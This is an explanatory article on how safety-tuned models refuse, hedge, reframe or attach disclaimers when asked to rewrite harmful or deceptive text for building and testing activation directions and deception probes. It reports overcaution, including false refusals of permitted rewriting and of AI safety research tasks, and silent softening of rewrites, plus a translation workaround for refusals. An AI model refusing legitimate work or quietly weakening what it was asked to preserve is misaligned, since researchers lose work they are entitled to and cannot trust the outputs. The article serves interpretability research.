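# How safety-tuned models weaken harmful or deceptive text when they rewrite it for interpretability research

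## Activation directions and the rewrites used to test them

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a language model as it processes text. Much of this work involves looking for an internal signal that accompanies a concept, such as dishonesty. To find the signal, researchers need example texts that contain the concept and others that lack it. They also need to check that the signal persists when the wording changes. Writing all these variants by hand is slow, so researchers often instruct a second language model, the rewriter, to change the wording but keep the meaning.

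A model told to preserve a text's meaning may fail to do so when that meaning is harmful. Developers train most commercial models to avoid producing harmful text, so the model may refuse, tone the text down or add a warning. The researcher can end up with a text that is still labeled "deceptive" but is much less deceptive than the original.

### From texts to a direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers, so it can be pictured as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. The method assumes that activations from texts with a given concept lie, on average, further along some line in that space than activations from texts without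 it. A vector pointing along that line is an activation direction.

A contrastive pair is two texts meant to differ only in one concept, such as deception. For example, in both texts a customer asks a company's AI assistant about their files, and the assistant's private notes state that last night's backup failed. In one text the assistant replies that all files are safe, and in the other it admits that the backup failed.

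Given many such pairs, the simplest recipe is the difference of means. The researcher runs every text through the model, records its activation at one chosen layer, averages the deceptive texts and the honest texts separately, and subtracts:

d = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean activation of the deceptive texts and μ⁻ is that of the honest ones. To score a new text with activation x, the researcher projects x onto the direction d by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products (d · x). A higher score places the text further toward the deceptive side. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) points out that when the texts come in matched pairs with equal weight, d is also the average of the differences within each pair. Pairs are useful because whatever the two texts share cancels out in the subtraction.

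Researchers need one vector per text, but a text has many tokens, so they either take the activation at the last token or average over several. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), an early method called Activation Addition used the difference between the activations of a single pair of texts, and its successor, Contrastive Activation Addition, averaged the differences over many pairs. Both methods then add the vector to the model's activations while it writes to push its output toward the concept, which researchers call steering.

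Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used pairs of texts that differ only in their opening instruction. They took 306 true statements and cut the last five words from each, so that the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely ("The planet Pluto was reclassified as"). In each pair, one instruction says that the assistant is honest and the other says that it is deceptive. They recorded activations only on the statement, because the word "honest" or "deceptive" in the instruction would reveal which version it was.

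### What else a direction can pick up

Most pairs are less closely matched. Deceptive replies may be longer than honest ones, sound more polished, or contain more reassuring words. Features like these, which vary with the concept but are not of interest themselves, are called nuisance variables. The usual ones are length, tone, vocabulary and format. Subtraction removes only what the two classes have in common, so any consistent difference between them ends up in the direction.

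Suppose, for example, that each activation has two numbers, the first tracking deception and the second tracking length. If deceptive and honest texts are equally long, their means might be (3, 1) and (1, 1), which gives d = (2, 0), and length has no effect on the score. If the deceptive texts are also longer, the means might be (3, 3) and (1, 1), which gives d = (2, 2). A long honest text at (1, 4) then scores 2 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 10, while a short deceptive text at (3, 1) scores only 8. Testing on the original texts would not reveal this problem, because the long texts there are the deceptive ones.

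Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, documented a case of this with a different concept: whether a prompt comes from a test of the model or from an ordinary user. Earlier researchers had trained probes (simple classifiers that work on activations) to tell benchmark questions from chat messages. Those two kinds of text differ in purpose, but also in length, with a median of 248 characters against 113, and in layout. Devbunova evened out the lengths and then had a rewriter, DeepSeek-V3, turn ordinary chat requests into quiz-style items. The probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. When the rewriter gave the requests a formal academic tone and left the layout alone, the share was about zero. So the probe was mostly reading layout. (It used logistic regression, which fits a boundary between the classes, where the recipe above subtracts means. Both methods can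 absorb a nuisance variable.)

Deception probes have a similar weakness. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two existing probes on honest text that resembles deception: sarcasm, replies to a request for "wrong answers only", an actor rehearsing a deceptive line, and a translator translating one. The probes often flagged these as deceptive. Gupta and colleagues advise anyone who uses contrastive data to check that no incidental feature separates the two classes.

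Pairs can be matched more closely to reduce unwanted differences. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) did this for five personality traits, using 200 sentence pairs per trait with the same length, topic and sentence structure. But matching has limits. Even when the wording is identical, a perfect score on familiar text is weak evidence that a direction tracks deception in general. Bajwa and Poesio used identically worded pairs in which only the context made an answer deceptive. They measured how often a randomly chosen deceptive example scores above a randomly chosen honest one, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Their difference-of-means direction, averaged over tokens, reached 1.000 on held-out statements of the same kind and 0.992 on a new set that also varied only the context. On role-play scenarios where the honest and deceptive answers themselves differed, none of their probes exceeded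 0.706. Part of that drop may come from the small model, since an earlier probe on a 70-billion-parameter model had reached 0.964 on the same scenarios.

### Two uses of rewriting

The other precaution is rewording. Researchers want a concept-preserving rewrite, which changes surface features such as length, tone or vocabulary but keeps the concept at the same strength. They use these rewrites in two ways, and a bad rewrite causes a different problem in each.

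To test an existing direction, a researcher rewords some texts, scores them again and looks for a change. Devbunova's quiz-style items are a test of this kind. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did something close to it with true and false statements, adding typos, scrambling the word order or translating them into French and Spanish. They refitted their probes on the altered text each time, so they tested whether true and false statements remain separable at all, and separation got worse as the statements looked less like ordinary text. They used text-altering software and a translation model, and their material was mostly quiz facts, which give a rewriter little reason to tone anything down. If a safety-tuned model rewords a set of lies and the deception scores fall, the scores alone can't show whether the direction depended on the old wording or correctly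 detected that the new texts contain less deception.

When researchers use rewrites to build a direction, they add them to the dataset from which they compute it. This is meant to make every format or tone appear in both classes, so that it no longer separates them. When Devbunova trained a new probe on a mixture that included the quiz-style rewrites, labeled as ordinary requests, the share of such rewrites mistaken for tests fell from 94.5% to 7.2%. The held-out prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, so this result is weak evidence of how the probe would handle formats it wasn't trained on. A weakened rewrite used this way makes the direction itself wrong, before any testing, because it enters the average for the deceptive class.

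Even a model that rewrites text willingly can add things that change a measurement. Some of Devbunova's quiz-style rewrites of harmless material came back with unwanted answers filled in. The original probe classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests with those answers in place, and 94–95% after Devbunova removed them. The answers had been hiding a good part of the format effect.

The dataset in *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) depends even more heavily on models. One model wrote five role instructions for each of 275 characters, and the models under study answered 240 questions in character. Another model graded how fully each answer took on the role, and the researchers dropped answers that fell short, including refusals, before averaging activations. This pipeline generates text instead of rewording it, but it raises the same question of whether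 a text matches its label.

### Safety tuning and the conflict over harmful text

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across a large body of text. The resulting base model will continue more or less any text in whatever voice the text suggests. Further training on example conversations and feedback on its answers turns it into an assistant, and the part of this training that teaches it to decline or moderate harmful output is called safety tuning. For years, safety tuning usually taught models either to comply in full or to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the replacement that OpenAI built into GPT-5. During training, each answer to a safety-related prompt gets a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. An answer that does everything the user asked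 but seriously breaks policy gets a reward of 1 × 0 = 0, while a cautious, partial answer might get, for illustration, 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model therefore learns to give a milder version of what the user wanted whenever one is possible.

Yuan and colleagues tested requests from ChatGPT users, not paraphrasing for research, so applying their result to rewriters is an inference, though it seems a fair one. If a rewriter's training treats the source text as harmful, a softened rewrite gets some reward, as a partial answer to a harmful request does, while a faithful rewrite is like a full answer and gets none.

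A developer can try to make an exception for rewriting. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behavior, models should comply with limited requests to paraphrase, translate or summarize restricted or sensitive text that the user supplies, because the user already has it. Many research rewrites should therefore be allowed. But the model may not add new disallowed material, even for research, and other rules still apply, including a ban on facilitating illicit behavior. That ban could plausibly cover writing a new, equally convincing version of a message that defrauds a customer. The model's training would then push it to remove the harm it was told to keep.

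In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a roommate ad that excludes white people. The approved answer compromises by explaining that it can't include the exclusion, then supplying a friendly ad without it. The user is asking for new text rather than a paraphrase, but a rewriter that made the same change without explaining it would return a harmless ad that was still labeled discriminatory in the researcher's spreadsheet.

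Researchers outside interpretability have encountered similar problems. *What's Taboo for You?* (2025) studied how a safety-tuned model changes sensitive text when asked only to paraphrase it. In *LLM in the Loop* (2025), the rewriter sometimes replied "Sorry, I cannot assist with that" even when asked to remove the toxicity from posts.

### Five rewrites of the backup message

In the earlier example, an assistant recorded a failed backup in its notes but told the customer, "All your files are safe." A researcher asks a rewriter to make that reply more formal and keep its meaning. Five possible rewrites follow.

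| Output | Text | What happens to the deception |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful rewrite | "We can confirm that every one of your files is secure." | Intact |
| Softened rewrite | "At present, most files should be fine." | A flat falsehood becomes a hedged guess |
| Reframed rewrite | "The assistant wrongly told the customer that every file was secure." | A true report about a lie replaces the lie |
| Rewrite with a warning | "We can confirm that every one of your files is secure. Please note that this would mislead the customer if the backup failed." | The lie stays, followed by a comment that exposes it |
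| Refusal | "I can't help write a message that misleads a customer." | No rewrite at all |

The softened and reframed versions are sanitized rewrites, which carry less of the harmful or deceptive concept than their source. The version with a warning is a partial refusal, and the last version is a full refusal.

The full refusal is obvious to anyone who opens the file, and a search for "I can't help" will find most others like it. The warning is also obvious to anyone who reads to the end, but someone who checks only the first sentence will miss it. It affects the measurement because a researcher who records the activation at the last token will record the end of the warning.

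An attentive reader can easily catch the reframed version because the speaker has changed, but an automatic check may well pass it. The sentence is about deception and mentions the customer and the files, so a keyword filter would pass it, and a model asked whether the text "involves" dishonesty might too. A direction could also misclassify it as deceptive, since the probes that Gupta and colleagues tested often flagged honest recitals of deceptive lines.

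A quick check is most likely to miss the softened version. It has the right speaker, the right topic and about the right length, and hedging is normal in the formal business English the researcher asked for. It might also be true, since a failed backup doesn't mean that any files are lost. To see that the deception has weakened, someone has to compare the rewrite with both the original reply and the notes, and grade how strongly each version deceives instead of just labeling it deceptive or not.

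## Refusals and added disclaimers

Of the five outputs in the backup example, the full refusal is the easiest to spot and the one researchers have measured most often. Most of these measurements come from hate speech research on detoxification, the task of having a language model rewrite abusive posts as civil ones. Unlike a concept-preserving rewrite, detoxification is meant to remove the harm, but it still shows how safety-tuned models respond when asked to reword offensive text.

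### Full, partial and false refusal

Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, define the terms formally. A request x consists of an instruction and a text, and the model M returns an output y = M(x). Three functions, each equal to 0 or 1, sort the possible cases:

- g(x) = 1 if the model ought to reject the instruction, for example because it asks for an endorsement of hatred.
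- r(y) = 1 if the output is a refusal.
- s(y) = 1 if the output contains moralizing or safety advice that the user didn't ask for.

A full refusal is any output with r(y) = 1. It is a false refusal if g(x) = 0, meaning the instruction was acceptable, and a correct refusal if g(x) = 1. A partial refusal has r(y) = 0 and s(y) = 1, so the model completed the task but added a comment. Im and colleagues track the toxicity of the text with a separate function that these definitions don't use. Every detoxification request contains toxic text, so toxicity alone can't justify a refusal.

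Whether a refusal is false therefore depends on a judgment about the instruction, and people disagree about whether a request to rewrite harmful text is itself harmful. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) count a refusal to translate a harmful sentence or classify its sentiment as an error, but they count a refusal to rephrase harmful text as correct, since rephrasing can itself be a harmful instruction. One of their examples asks for a more persuasive version of a call to bomb civilian infrastructure. An interpretability researcher who wants a more formal version of a threat is asking for something similar. OpenAI's Model Spec lets models paraphrase sensitive text that the user supplies, so under it the same refusal might count as an error, though the dataset is missing a text in both cases.

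Some refusals are hard to recognize. Maskey and colleagues had GPT-4o sort responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, which offer an alternative without doing what the user asked. If a researcher asked for a formal version of the backup lie and got back "Here is an honest way to tell the customer about the backup," that would be an indirect refusal. A search for apologies would miss it, and a script that saves every response would record it as a rewrite.

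### Refusal rates on hate speech

Im and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, Google and Alibaba. They took about 47,000 toxic texts from three English datasets and gave every model the same instruction, "Detoxify the text while preserving the original meaning." Another model, Microsoft's Phi-4, judged the outputs. Im and colleagues counted partial refusals as refusals, so their refusal rates cover both missing rewrites and rewrites with an added lecture.

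Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5% and depended heavily on which of the three datasets was being rewritten. On ParaDetox, Mixtral had the lowest rate, 3.7%, and Gemma 3 27B had the highest, 20.1%. On HateXplain, Mixtral refused 32.5% of the time, the highest rate for any model on any dataset. Im and colleagues think HateXplain drew more refusals because its posts name so many social groups. A model that rarely refuses on one dataset may refuse often on another, so a researcher can't choose a rewriter from a published ranking alone.

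The low figures are less certain than the high ones. In a check on 200 outputs, half of which Phi-4 had flagged, its verdicts matched the human consensus 87% of the time, while the two human annotators agreed with each other 94.5% of the time. If 5% of the outputs Phi-4 passed were actually refusals, a reported refusal rate of 3% would mean a true rate of nearly 8%. If Phi-4 instead missed 5% of all refusals, the rate would change little.

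Models tended to refuse the more toxic texts. Im and colleagues scored the posts with a toxicity classifier and found that, for almost every model, the refused posts had a higher average score than the whole dataset. The exceptions were Mistral on the Davidson dataset, where the two averages were nearly equal, and Mistral and Gemma 2 on ParaDetox.

Swearing seemed to matter less. About half of the refused posts in Davidson contained a swear word, compared with about 60% in ParaDetox and 20% in HateXplain, so the models also refused many posts without swearing. Estimating how much a swear word raises the chance of refusal would require knowing how common swearing is in the posts the models accepted. Length and grammatical complexity made little difference.

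The target of the abuse did make a difference. For each category c of target, Im and colleagues computed a bias ratio:

R_c = (share of c among refused texts) / (share of c in the whole dataset)

A category's refusal ratio is its share of the refusals divided by its share of the dataset. Averaged across models and datasets, the ratio was highest for nationality (1.63), followed by religion (1.49) and political ideology (1.36), and lowest for gender and sex (0.81). Multiplying a ratio by the overall refusal rate gives a rough rate for the category. For example, a model that refused 20% of all texts would refuse about 33% of those about nationality and 16% of those about gender and sex. Individual models differed from these averages. For sexual orientation, the ratio was 0.70 in Mixtral and 1.43 in GPT-4o mini.

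These ratios matter for an activation dataset because refusals can change its mix of topics. If the rewriter refuses hateful posts about nationality but rewrites nearly all the harmless posts on the same subject, nationality becomes rarer in the hateful class. Topic is then a nuisance variable, even if the researcher balanced it at the start. This is an inference from the ratios, since Im and colleagues didn't study activations.

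Refusal rates also varied by language. Gemma 2 refused more than 40% of Spanish posts, while GPT-4o mini refused only 0.44% of Chinese ones, although the posts themselves differed between languages. Im and colleagues used this gap to get around refusals by translating HateXplain posts into Chinese, having GPT-4o mini detoxify them in Chinese, and translating the results back into English. Refusals fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. This workaround is risky when the rewrite has to preserve the concept, because each translation could weaken it. The experiment can't show how much the translations weakened the posts, since the model was removing toxicity between them.

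GPT-4o mini refused far more often when researchers used it to build ParaDeHate, a dataset of hateful posts paired with civil versions. *LLM in the Loop* reports that the model failed to rewrite 4,103 of 11,905 posts, or 34%. A second, longer prompt recovered 474. The researchers dropped the remaining 3,629 and kept 8,276 pairs. The refusal rate was higher than the one Im and colleagues found, even though they used the same model and also counted disclaimers as refusals. The material probably explains part of the gap, because ParaDeHate used only posts labeled as hate speech, while Im and colleagues included posts that were merely offensive. The prompts also differed.

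The 4,103 may not all be refusals, though. The pipeline also included checks on meaning and remaining toxicity, which were supposed to discard bad rewrites. But 11,905 minus 4,103 plus 474 is exactly 8,276, so no discards were counted separately. Either the checks removed nothing or the 4,103 already includes what they removed.

The second prompt specified "clear, empathetic, and inclusive speech", so the 474 rewrites recovered with it followed a different instruction from the other 7,802. This difference hardly matters in a detoxification dataset, but it would be a problem in an activation dataset. The texts that needed a second attempt would be the most objectionable by the model's standards, and their rewrites would share a style that the rest lacked.

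### The effect of the task and the stated purpose

Maskey and colleagues show how much refusal can depend on the task. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twelve kinds of request containing sensitive text. The model wrongly refused 36.7% of translation requests, 27.7% of sentiment requests and 24.0% of keyword requests, but only 1.6% of requests to label each word's part of speech and 0.5% of requests to shuffle the words. The translation figure comes from just 49 prompts, but the keyword figure comes from 645. A list of keywords is no more dangerous than a list of nouns and verbs, so differences in harm don't explain the pattern. The model may respond more to a text's meaning when the task requires using it. If so, it would also be prone to wrongly refusing paraphrasing requests.

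An informal test, *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, found that honestly explaining the purpose of a request can increase refusals. The author gave four models 100 harmful queries with their context and asked for safe paraphrases of the same length and technical level, repeating the test three times. Adding the words "for AI safety research" made Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refuse more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't refuse but gave incomplete or lower-quality output, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the task. This is one person's experiment with one phrase on models that are now long outdated, and the task was again to remove harm.

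*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) provides related evidence from a more careful evaluation, in which researchers gave models AI research tasks with either a safety-related or a general motivation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 refused the safety-related tasks much more often, sometimes saying they weren't comfortable with the research. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 refused far less on both kinds. The tasks didn't involve paraphrasing, but the results suggest that the effect isn't limited to one forum post. This may be because safety research often describes deception, sabotage or misuse, so naming the field makes a request look more like the ones that safety training targets. Researchers can test for the effect by trying a prompt with and without the explanation on a small sample, and counting refusals separately for the harmful and harmless texts.

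### Requests to keep the harm

Detoxification studies cannot show how often a model would refuse to rewrite harmful text when asked to preserve the harm. It would plausibly refuse more often than in detoxification, where only the input is harmful. A faithful rewrite of a threat is also harmful, which gives the model a second reason to refuse.

However, two differences could make refusals less common in interpretability research. First, the word "detoxify" signals that the text is toxic, while a request to make something more formal doesn't. Second, deception is less conspicuous than abuse. "All your files are safe" contains nothing offensive, and a rewriter that sees the sentence without the assistant's notes can't identify it as a lie. A rewriter may be least likely to refuse when it has the least information about the text, but it then also lacks the information it needs to keep the deception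 intact.

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied tasks closer to rewriting for interpretability research. They asked nine models to perform ordinary tasks, such as translating, summarizing or polishing, on 1,357 texts that an OpenAI moderation classifier had flagged as harmful. They then ran the same classifier on the outputs. Averaged over the models, it flagged 51% of the translations, 40% of the summaries and 32% of the polished texts.

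Polishing improves the wording and leaves the content alone, so it resembles a concept-preserving rewrite. A faithful polish of a harmful text should usually still be harmful, but the classifier rated about two-thirds of the polished texts as not harmful. Some of these were presumably refusals and some were softened. Others may have been faithful, because Chu and colleagues had selected source texts that scored above the classifier's threshold, and a small change in wording could push a borderline text below it. Their measure doesn't separate these cases, so two-thirds is closer to an upper limit on refusals than to an estimate.

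Their results also suggest caution about generalizing from hate speech, which led to harmful outputs least often of their ten categories of harm. On average, a hateful text led to a harmful output on 0.9 of the nine tasks, while a text with graphic violence did so on 4.8. Refusal rates measured on hate speech may therefore overestimate how often models refuse other harmful material. The ten categories did not include deception.

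The models that Im and colleagues tested are also old by the standards of late 2026, and developers have been trying for years to reduce needless refusals. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built an early test for such refusals, *XSTEST*, and called the problem exaggerated safety. In a July 2026 system card, a document that describes a model's testing, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model on benign requests. In its later card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics in the company's own tests. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra avoids unnecessary refusals better than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

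These results suggest that full refusals of harmless requests are less likely in general, but they don't measure how often models refuse to rewrite text or show that rewrites have become more faithful. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra also improved at "safely completing unsafe requests." A milder answer can count as a safe completion, so a newer rewriter might refuse fewer texts but weaken more of them. Chu and colleagues offer some evidence against a simple trend toward caution. Across their nine tasks, the classifier flagged 36% of outputs from GPT-5.2 and 22% from the older GPT-4 Turbo, so the newer model preserved more of the harmful content.

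A service can also replace a refusal with another model's answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that Claude Fable 5 handed some requests to Claude Opus 4.8 when outside evaluators tested it. On one index of ten tests, this happened on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. In a rewriting job, a similar arrangement could have one model write the harmless texts and another write many of the harmful ones. Any difference in their styles would then correlate with the concept being studied. A researcher can guard against this by recording which model produced each rewrite.

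### The texts that remain

Most pipelines delete refusals and keep the rest. This can weaken a dataset through a selection effect, even if every remaining rewrite is perfect, because the remaining texts may be milder than the full set the researcher started with.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 deceptive texts, concept strength is graded from 0 to 100. Half the texts are strong and score 90, and half are mild and score 50, so the average is 70. The rewriter refuses half of the strong texts and a tenth of the mild ones, and rewrites the others without changing their strength.

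| | Strong texts (score 90) | Mild texts (score 50) | All texts | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rewriting | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 70 |
| Refused | 250 | 50 | 300 | 83.3 |
| Remaining | 250 | 450 | 700 | 64.3 |

The average fell by 5.7 points even though the model did not soften any of the texts. A researcher who compared only the two averages could easily conclude that the model had toned the texts down, or that an activation direction was sensitive to wording.

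The size of the shift follows from a short formula. If s is a text's strength and q is its probability of refusal, then for a large dataset:

average of remaining texts = average of s − Cov(q, s) / (1 − average of q)

Cov(q, s) is the covariance, which is positive when stronger texts are more likely to be refused. In the example, the average of q is 0.3. For strong texts, q is 0.2 above its average and s is 20 points above its average, while for mild texts both are below average by the same amounts. The covariance is therefore 0.2 × 20 = 4, and the shift is 4 / 0.7 = 5.7. If the rewriter had refused 30% of each group, the covariance would be zero and the average strength would have stayed at 70. The refusal rate alone therefore gives little idea of the damage, and the researcher also has to know which texts the model refused.

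Im and colleagues found that refused hate speech posts were usually more toxic than average, which suggests that the covariance is often positive. It was probably positive in ParaDeHate too, where almost a third of the posts were dropped. *LLM in the Loop* suggests that these posts may have been meaningless or impossible to detoxify, but some may have been impossible to detoxify because they were extremely hateful.

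A newer model produced a small effect of this kind in a labeling task. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 label comments on news articles as toxic or not. They excluded 198 threads in which the model didn't choose any of the options for at least one comment. By human labels, 9% of the comments in those threads were toxic, compared with 7.5% in the sample they kept. The unusable answers weren't necessarily refusals. But because one unusable answer removed a whole thread, the comments that led to such answers may have differed from the rest by more than these averages suggest.

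When testing an existing direction, the researcher can easily correct for missing rewrites by comparing each rewrite with its own source and leaving out sources that have none. In the example, the rewrites of texts that scored 90 also score 90, and the rewrites of texts that scored 50 also score 50, so the apparent softening disappears. The researcher should report that the test then covers fewer of the strong texts.

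When building a direction, the researcher should drop the honest half of a contrastive pair if the rewriter refuses the deceptive half, so that the two classes still match in topic. That still leaves too few strong texts. One way to correct this is to weight each remaining text by 1 divided by the share of its group that remains. In the example, each strong text then counts as 2 and each mild text as 1.11, which restores the average of 70. But weighting can't make up for a kind of text that the rewriter always refuses, and it assumes that the remaining strong texts resemble the missing ones.

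Using several rewriters also reduces the losses. *SynthDetoxM* (Moskovskiy, Sushko et al., 2025) used nine open-weight models to detoxify posts in four languages. A classifier removed refusals, and the remaining rewrites were ranked by a score that combined low toxicity with similarity to the source. Any refusal the classifier missed would score badly because it has little in common with the post. With this method, a text can survive if just one model rewrites it well. If five rewriters each refused 20% of texts at random, all five would refuse the same text only about 3 times in 10,000. But real refusals aren't random. If most models refuse the same extreme texts, those texts will still be missing, and the strong texts that do survive will come disproportionately from the most permissive model. Switching to a refusal-reduced model is another option, but it has its own drawbacks.

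### Disclaimers

There is little evidence on how common partial refusals are, because Im and colleagues report them together with full refusals. They occur often enough that researchers write prompts to prevent them. The second ParaDeHate prompt, for example, prohibited "any commentary, disclaimers, or explanations" and included a warning that personal comments would "destroy the translation system".

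The warning in the backup example came after the rewrite, but a disclaimer can also come before it or in the middle:

- "Misleading customers can cause real harm, but here is a more formal version: We can confirm that every one of your files is secure."
- "We can confirm, subject to a check of last night's backup, that every one of your files is secure."

Safety training itself may encourage this variety. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) includes instructions for an editing model to tidy the refusals that developers use as training examples. The model is supposed to move any refusal statement to the beginning and merge multiple statements into one. These instructions suggest that refusal statements in the unedited examples sometimes appear later or more than once.

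Searching for stock phrases is an unreliable way to find disclaimers or refusals. Chu and colleagues point out that a model sometimes apologizes, continues with "but" or "however," and then supplies the harmful content anyway. A filter that deletes every output beginning with "Sorry" would discard these usable rewrites. In deception data, a refusal can also be the lie itself. If an assistant falsely tells a user, "I'm sorry, but I can't open that document," a faithful rewrite will contain the words that the filter matches. The filter would remove most lies of that type from the dataset and keep the other types.

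The obvious way to repair a rewrite with a disclaimer is to delete the disclaimer, since leaving it in would affect the activations. Whether this restores the text depends on where the disclaimer was. A comment at the end is the easiest to remove, because the model had already written the rewrite when it added the warning. Deletion works if the boundary is clear and the rewrite is faithful. But many current models reason before they answer, and that reasoning may make the rewrite cautious from the first word. The text may then already be milder than its source, even if the warning comes at the end.

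An opening comment creates more doubt because it may affect the text that follows. A language model generates each token from all the tokens before it, including its own, so after writing that misleading customers causes harm, it may write a weaker message than it otherwise would. Deleting the comment afterward wouldn't undo that effect. Researchers could measure it by collecting rewrites of matched sources with and without an opening comment, removing the comments, and grading the concept strength of what remains. Until someone does, a trimmed rewrite needs the same check against its source as any other.

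The ParaDeHate prompt told the model not to comment. This instruction avoids the need to edit out comments, but it may not make the model any less cautious. If the model softens the text anyway, researchers only lose the visible sign that it did so.

A disclaimer in the middle of a rewrite can be impossible to separate from the rest. In the second example above, a researcher could cut "subject to a check of last night's backup" and get an unqualified lie, but that lie would be stronger than anything the model wrote, and the text would be partly the researcher's work. In other cases, the caution is in the verb and there is no disclaimer to cut. If the model writes that the files "should be secure," the rewrite is softer than its source.

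## Softened and reframed text

A softened rewrite, like the hedged backup message, complies with the request but expresses the concept less strongly than the source. If a judge scores the concept's strength as s(x) in the source and s(x′) in the rewrite, using the same scale, the loss in strength is s(x) − s(x′). A faithful rewrite has a loss close to zero, but rarely exactly zero, because the same judge may score a text a few points differently on a second reading.

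The table applies five forms of softening to a schoolyard threat: "Tell the teacher, Sam, and I'll smash your bike tonight."

| Form | Rewrite | Missing element |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker words | "Tell the teacher, Sam, and I'll scratch your bike tonight." | The severity of the damage |
| Hedging | "Tell the teacher, Sam, and I might smash your bike tonight." | The certainty |
| Lost specifics | "Tell the teacher, Sam, and you'll be sorry." | What will happen, and when |
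| Removed intent | "Tell the teacher, Sam, and your bike will end up smashed tonight." | The person who plans to do it |
| Missing victim | "If anyone tells the teacher, a bike gets smashed tonight." | The target |

An editor could defend most of these changes as matters of style. The form of a change alone doesn't determine how much it weakens the text, since some readers will find "you'll be sorry" more menacing than the original.

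A reframed rewrite reports the harm, as in the backup example, or condemns it: "A boy threatened to smash Sam's bike, which is bullying."

A model caricatures harmful text when it replaces calculated harm with crude hostility. For example, it might rewrite the veiled threat "Nice bike, Sam. It would be a shame if the teacher heard anything" as "Shut up, you idiot, or I'll smash your bike!" The rewrite is ruder, and a toxicity classifier would probably score it higher, even though the quiet intimidation is gone.

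### Drift in harmless text

Models also change text that contains nothing harmful, so a difference between source and rewrite is weak evidence of caution. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three models rewrite 300 personal narratives under three different prompts. When the prompt asked only for a general improvement, every model shifted all 13 of the style features studied, and in the same directions. Vocabulary became more varied and punctuation more elaborate, while contractions and the first person became rarer. Losing the first person takes some of the voice out of a personal essay, but in a threat it could remove the intent, because "I" identifies who will do the harm.

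Models also change the meaning of text they rewrite. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, with an expert's feedback on each. The models changed the essays' meaning significantly even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars." Claude Haiku's grammar edit dropped the "perhaps" and added a condition the student hadn't set. Across the essays, the models roughly doubled the amount of emotional language, both positive and negative.

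That is the opposite of softening, but *CLEAR* (2025) found a slight move toward neutral when Llama 3.1 rewrote ordinary arguments to improve them. The originals were mildly positive on average, and the rewrites were slightly less positive. Sentiment became more than 20% more negative in 46% of the texts and more than 20% more positive in 27%. Ordinary drift can therefore raise or lower intensity, depending on the model, the prompt and the material.

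A researcher can separate drift in tone from caution about harm by having the same model rewrite harmless texts that are just as intense, such as furious restaurant reviews. If insults lose 8 points of strength on average and the reviews lose 6, only 2 points are specific to harmful content. Telling the model to keep the original tone might recover the 6 points but not the other 2.

### Paraphrase and translation of offensive text

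Few researchers have measured how much rewriting weakens offensive text. Machine translation researchers call this loss "deleted toxicity," meaning that the output contains fewer toxic items than the source. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) defines the term but, like earlier work, focuses on added toxicity because users of translation systems mind it more.

*What's Taboo for You?* provides the most direct measurement of softening in paraphrases. The researchers collected 23,347 web sentences containing slurs, slang and other sensitive expressions, and had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each one three times, using a prompt that didn't mention tone or offensiveness. The model refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests (0.3%).

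Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics then rated 1,250 of the originals and one paraphrase of each on a four-level scale, from formal or polite (1) to taboo (4). They didn't know which texts were originals and which were paraphrases.

| Level of the original | Paraphrases at the same level | Average change in level |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite (1) | 87.1% | +0.16 |
| Informal (2) | 51.8% | −0.38 |
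| Derogatory (3) | 37.9% | −0.87 |
| Taboo (4) | 15.6% | −1.7 |

About 84% of the taboo sentences fell by at least one level, and roughly half fell by exactly two, to informal. A researcher who checked only for refusals would have considered the job a near-complete success.

Inconsistent ratings could explain some of the fall, because a taboo sentence is already at the top of the scale and can only move down. But inconsistency alone would produce about as many moves up as down between any two levels, and a statistical test firmly ruled out such an even split. The two lowest levels are a bigger complication because they differ in formality, not harm, so a move from informal to formal may be ordinary drift. The clearest sign of a weakened concept is that 58.9% of the derogatory sentences came out as informal or polite.

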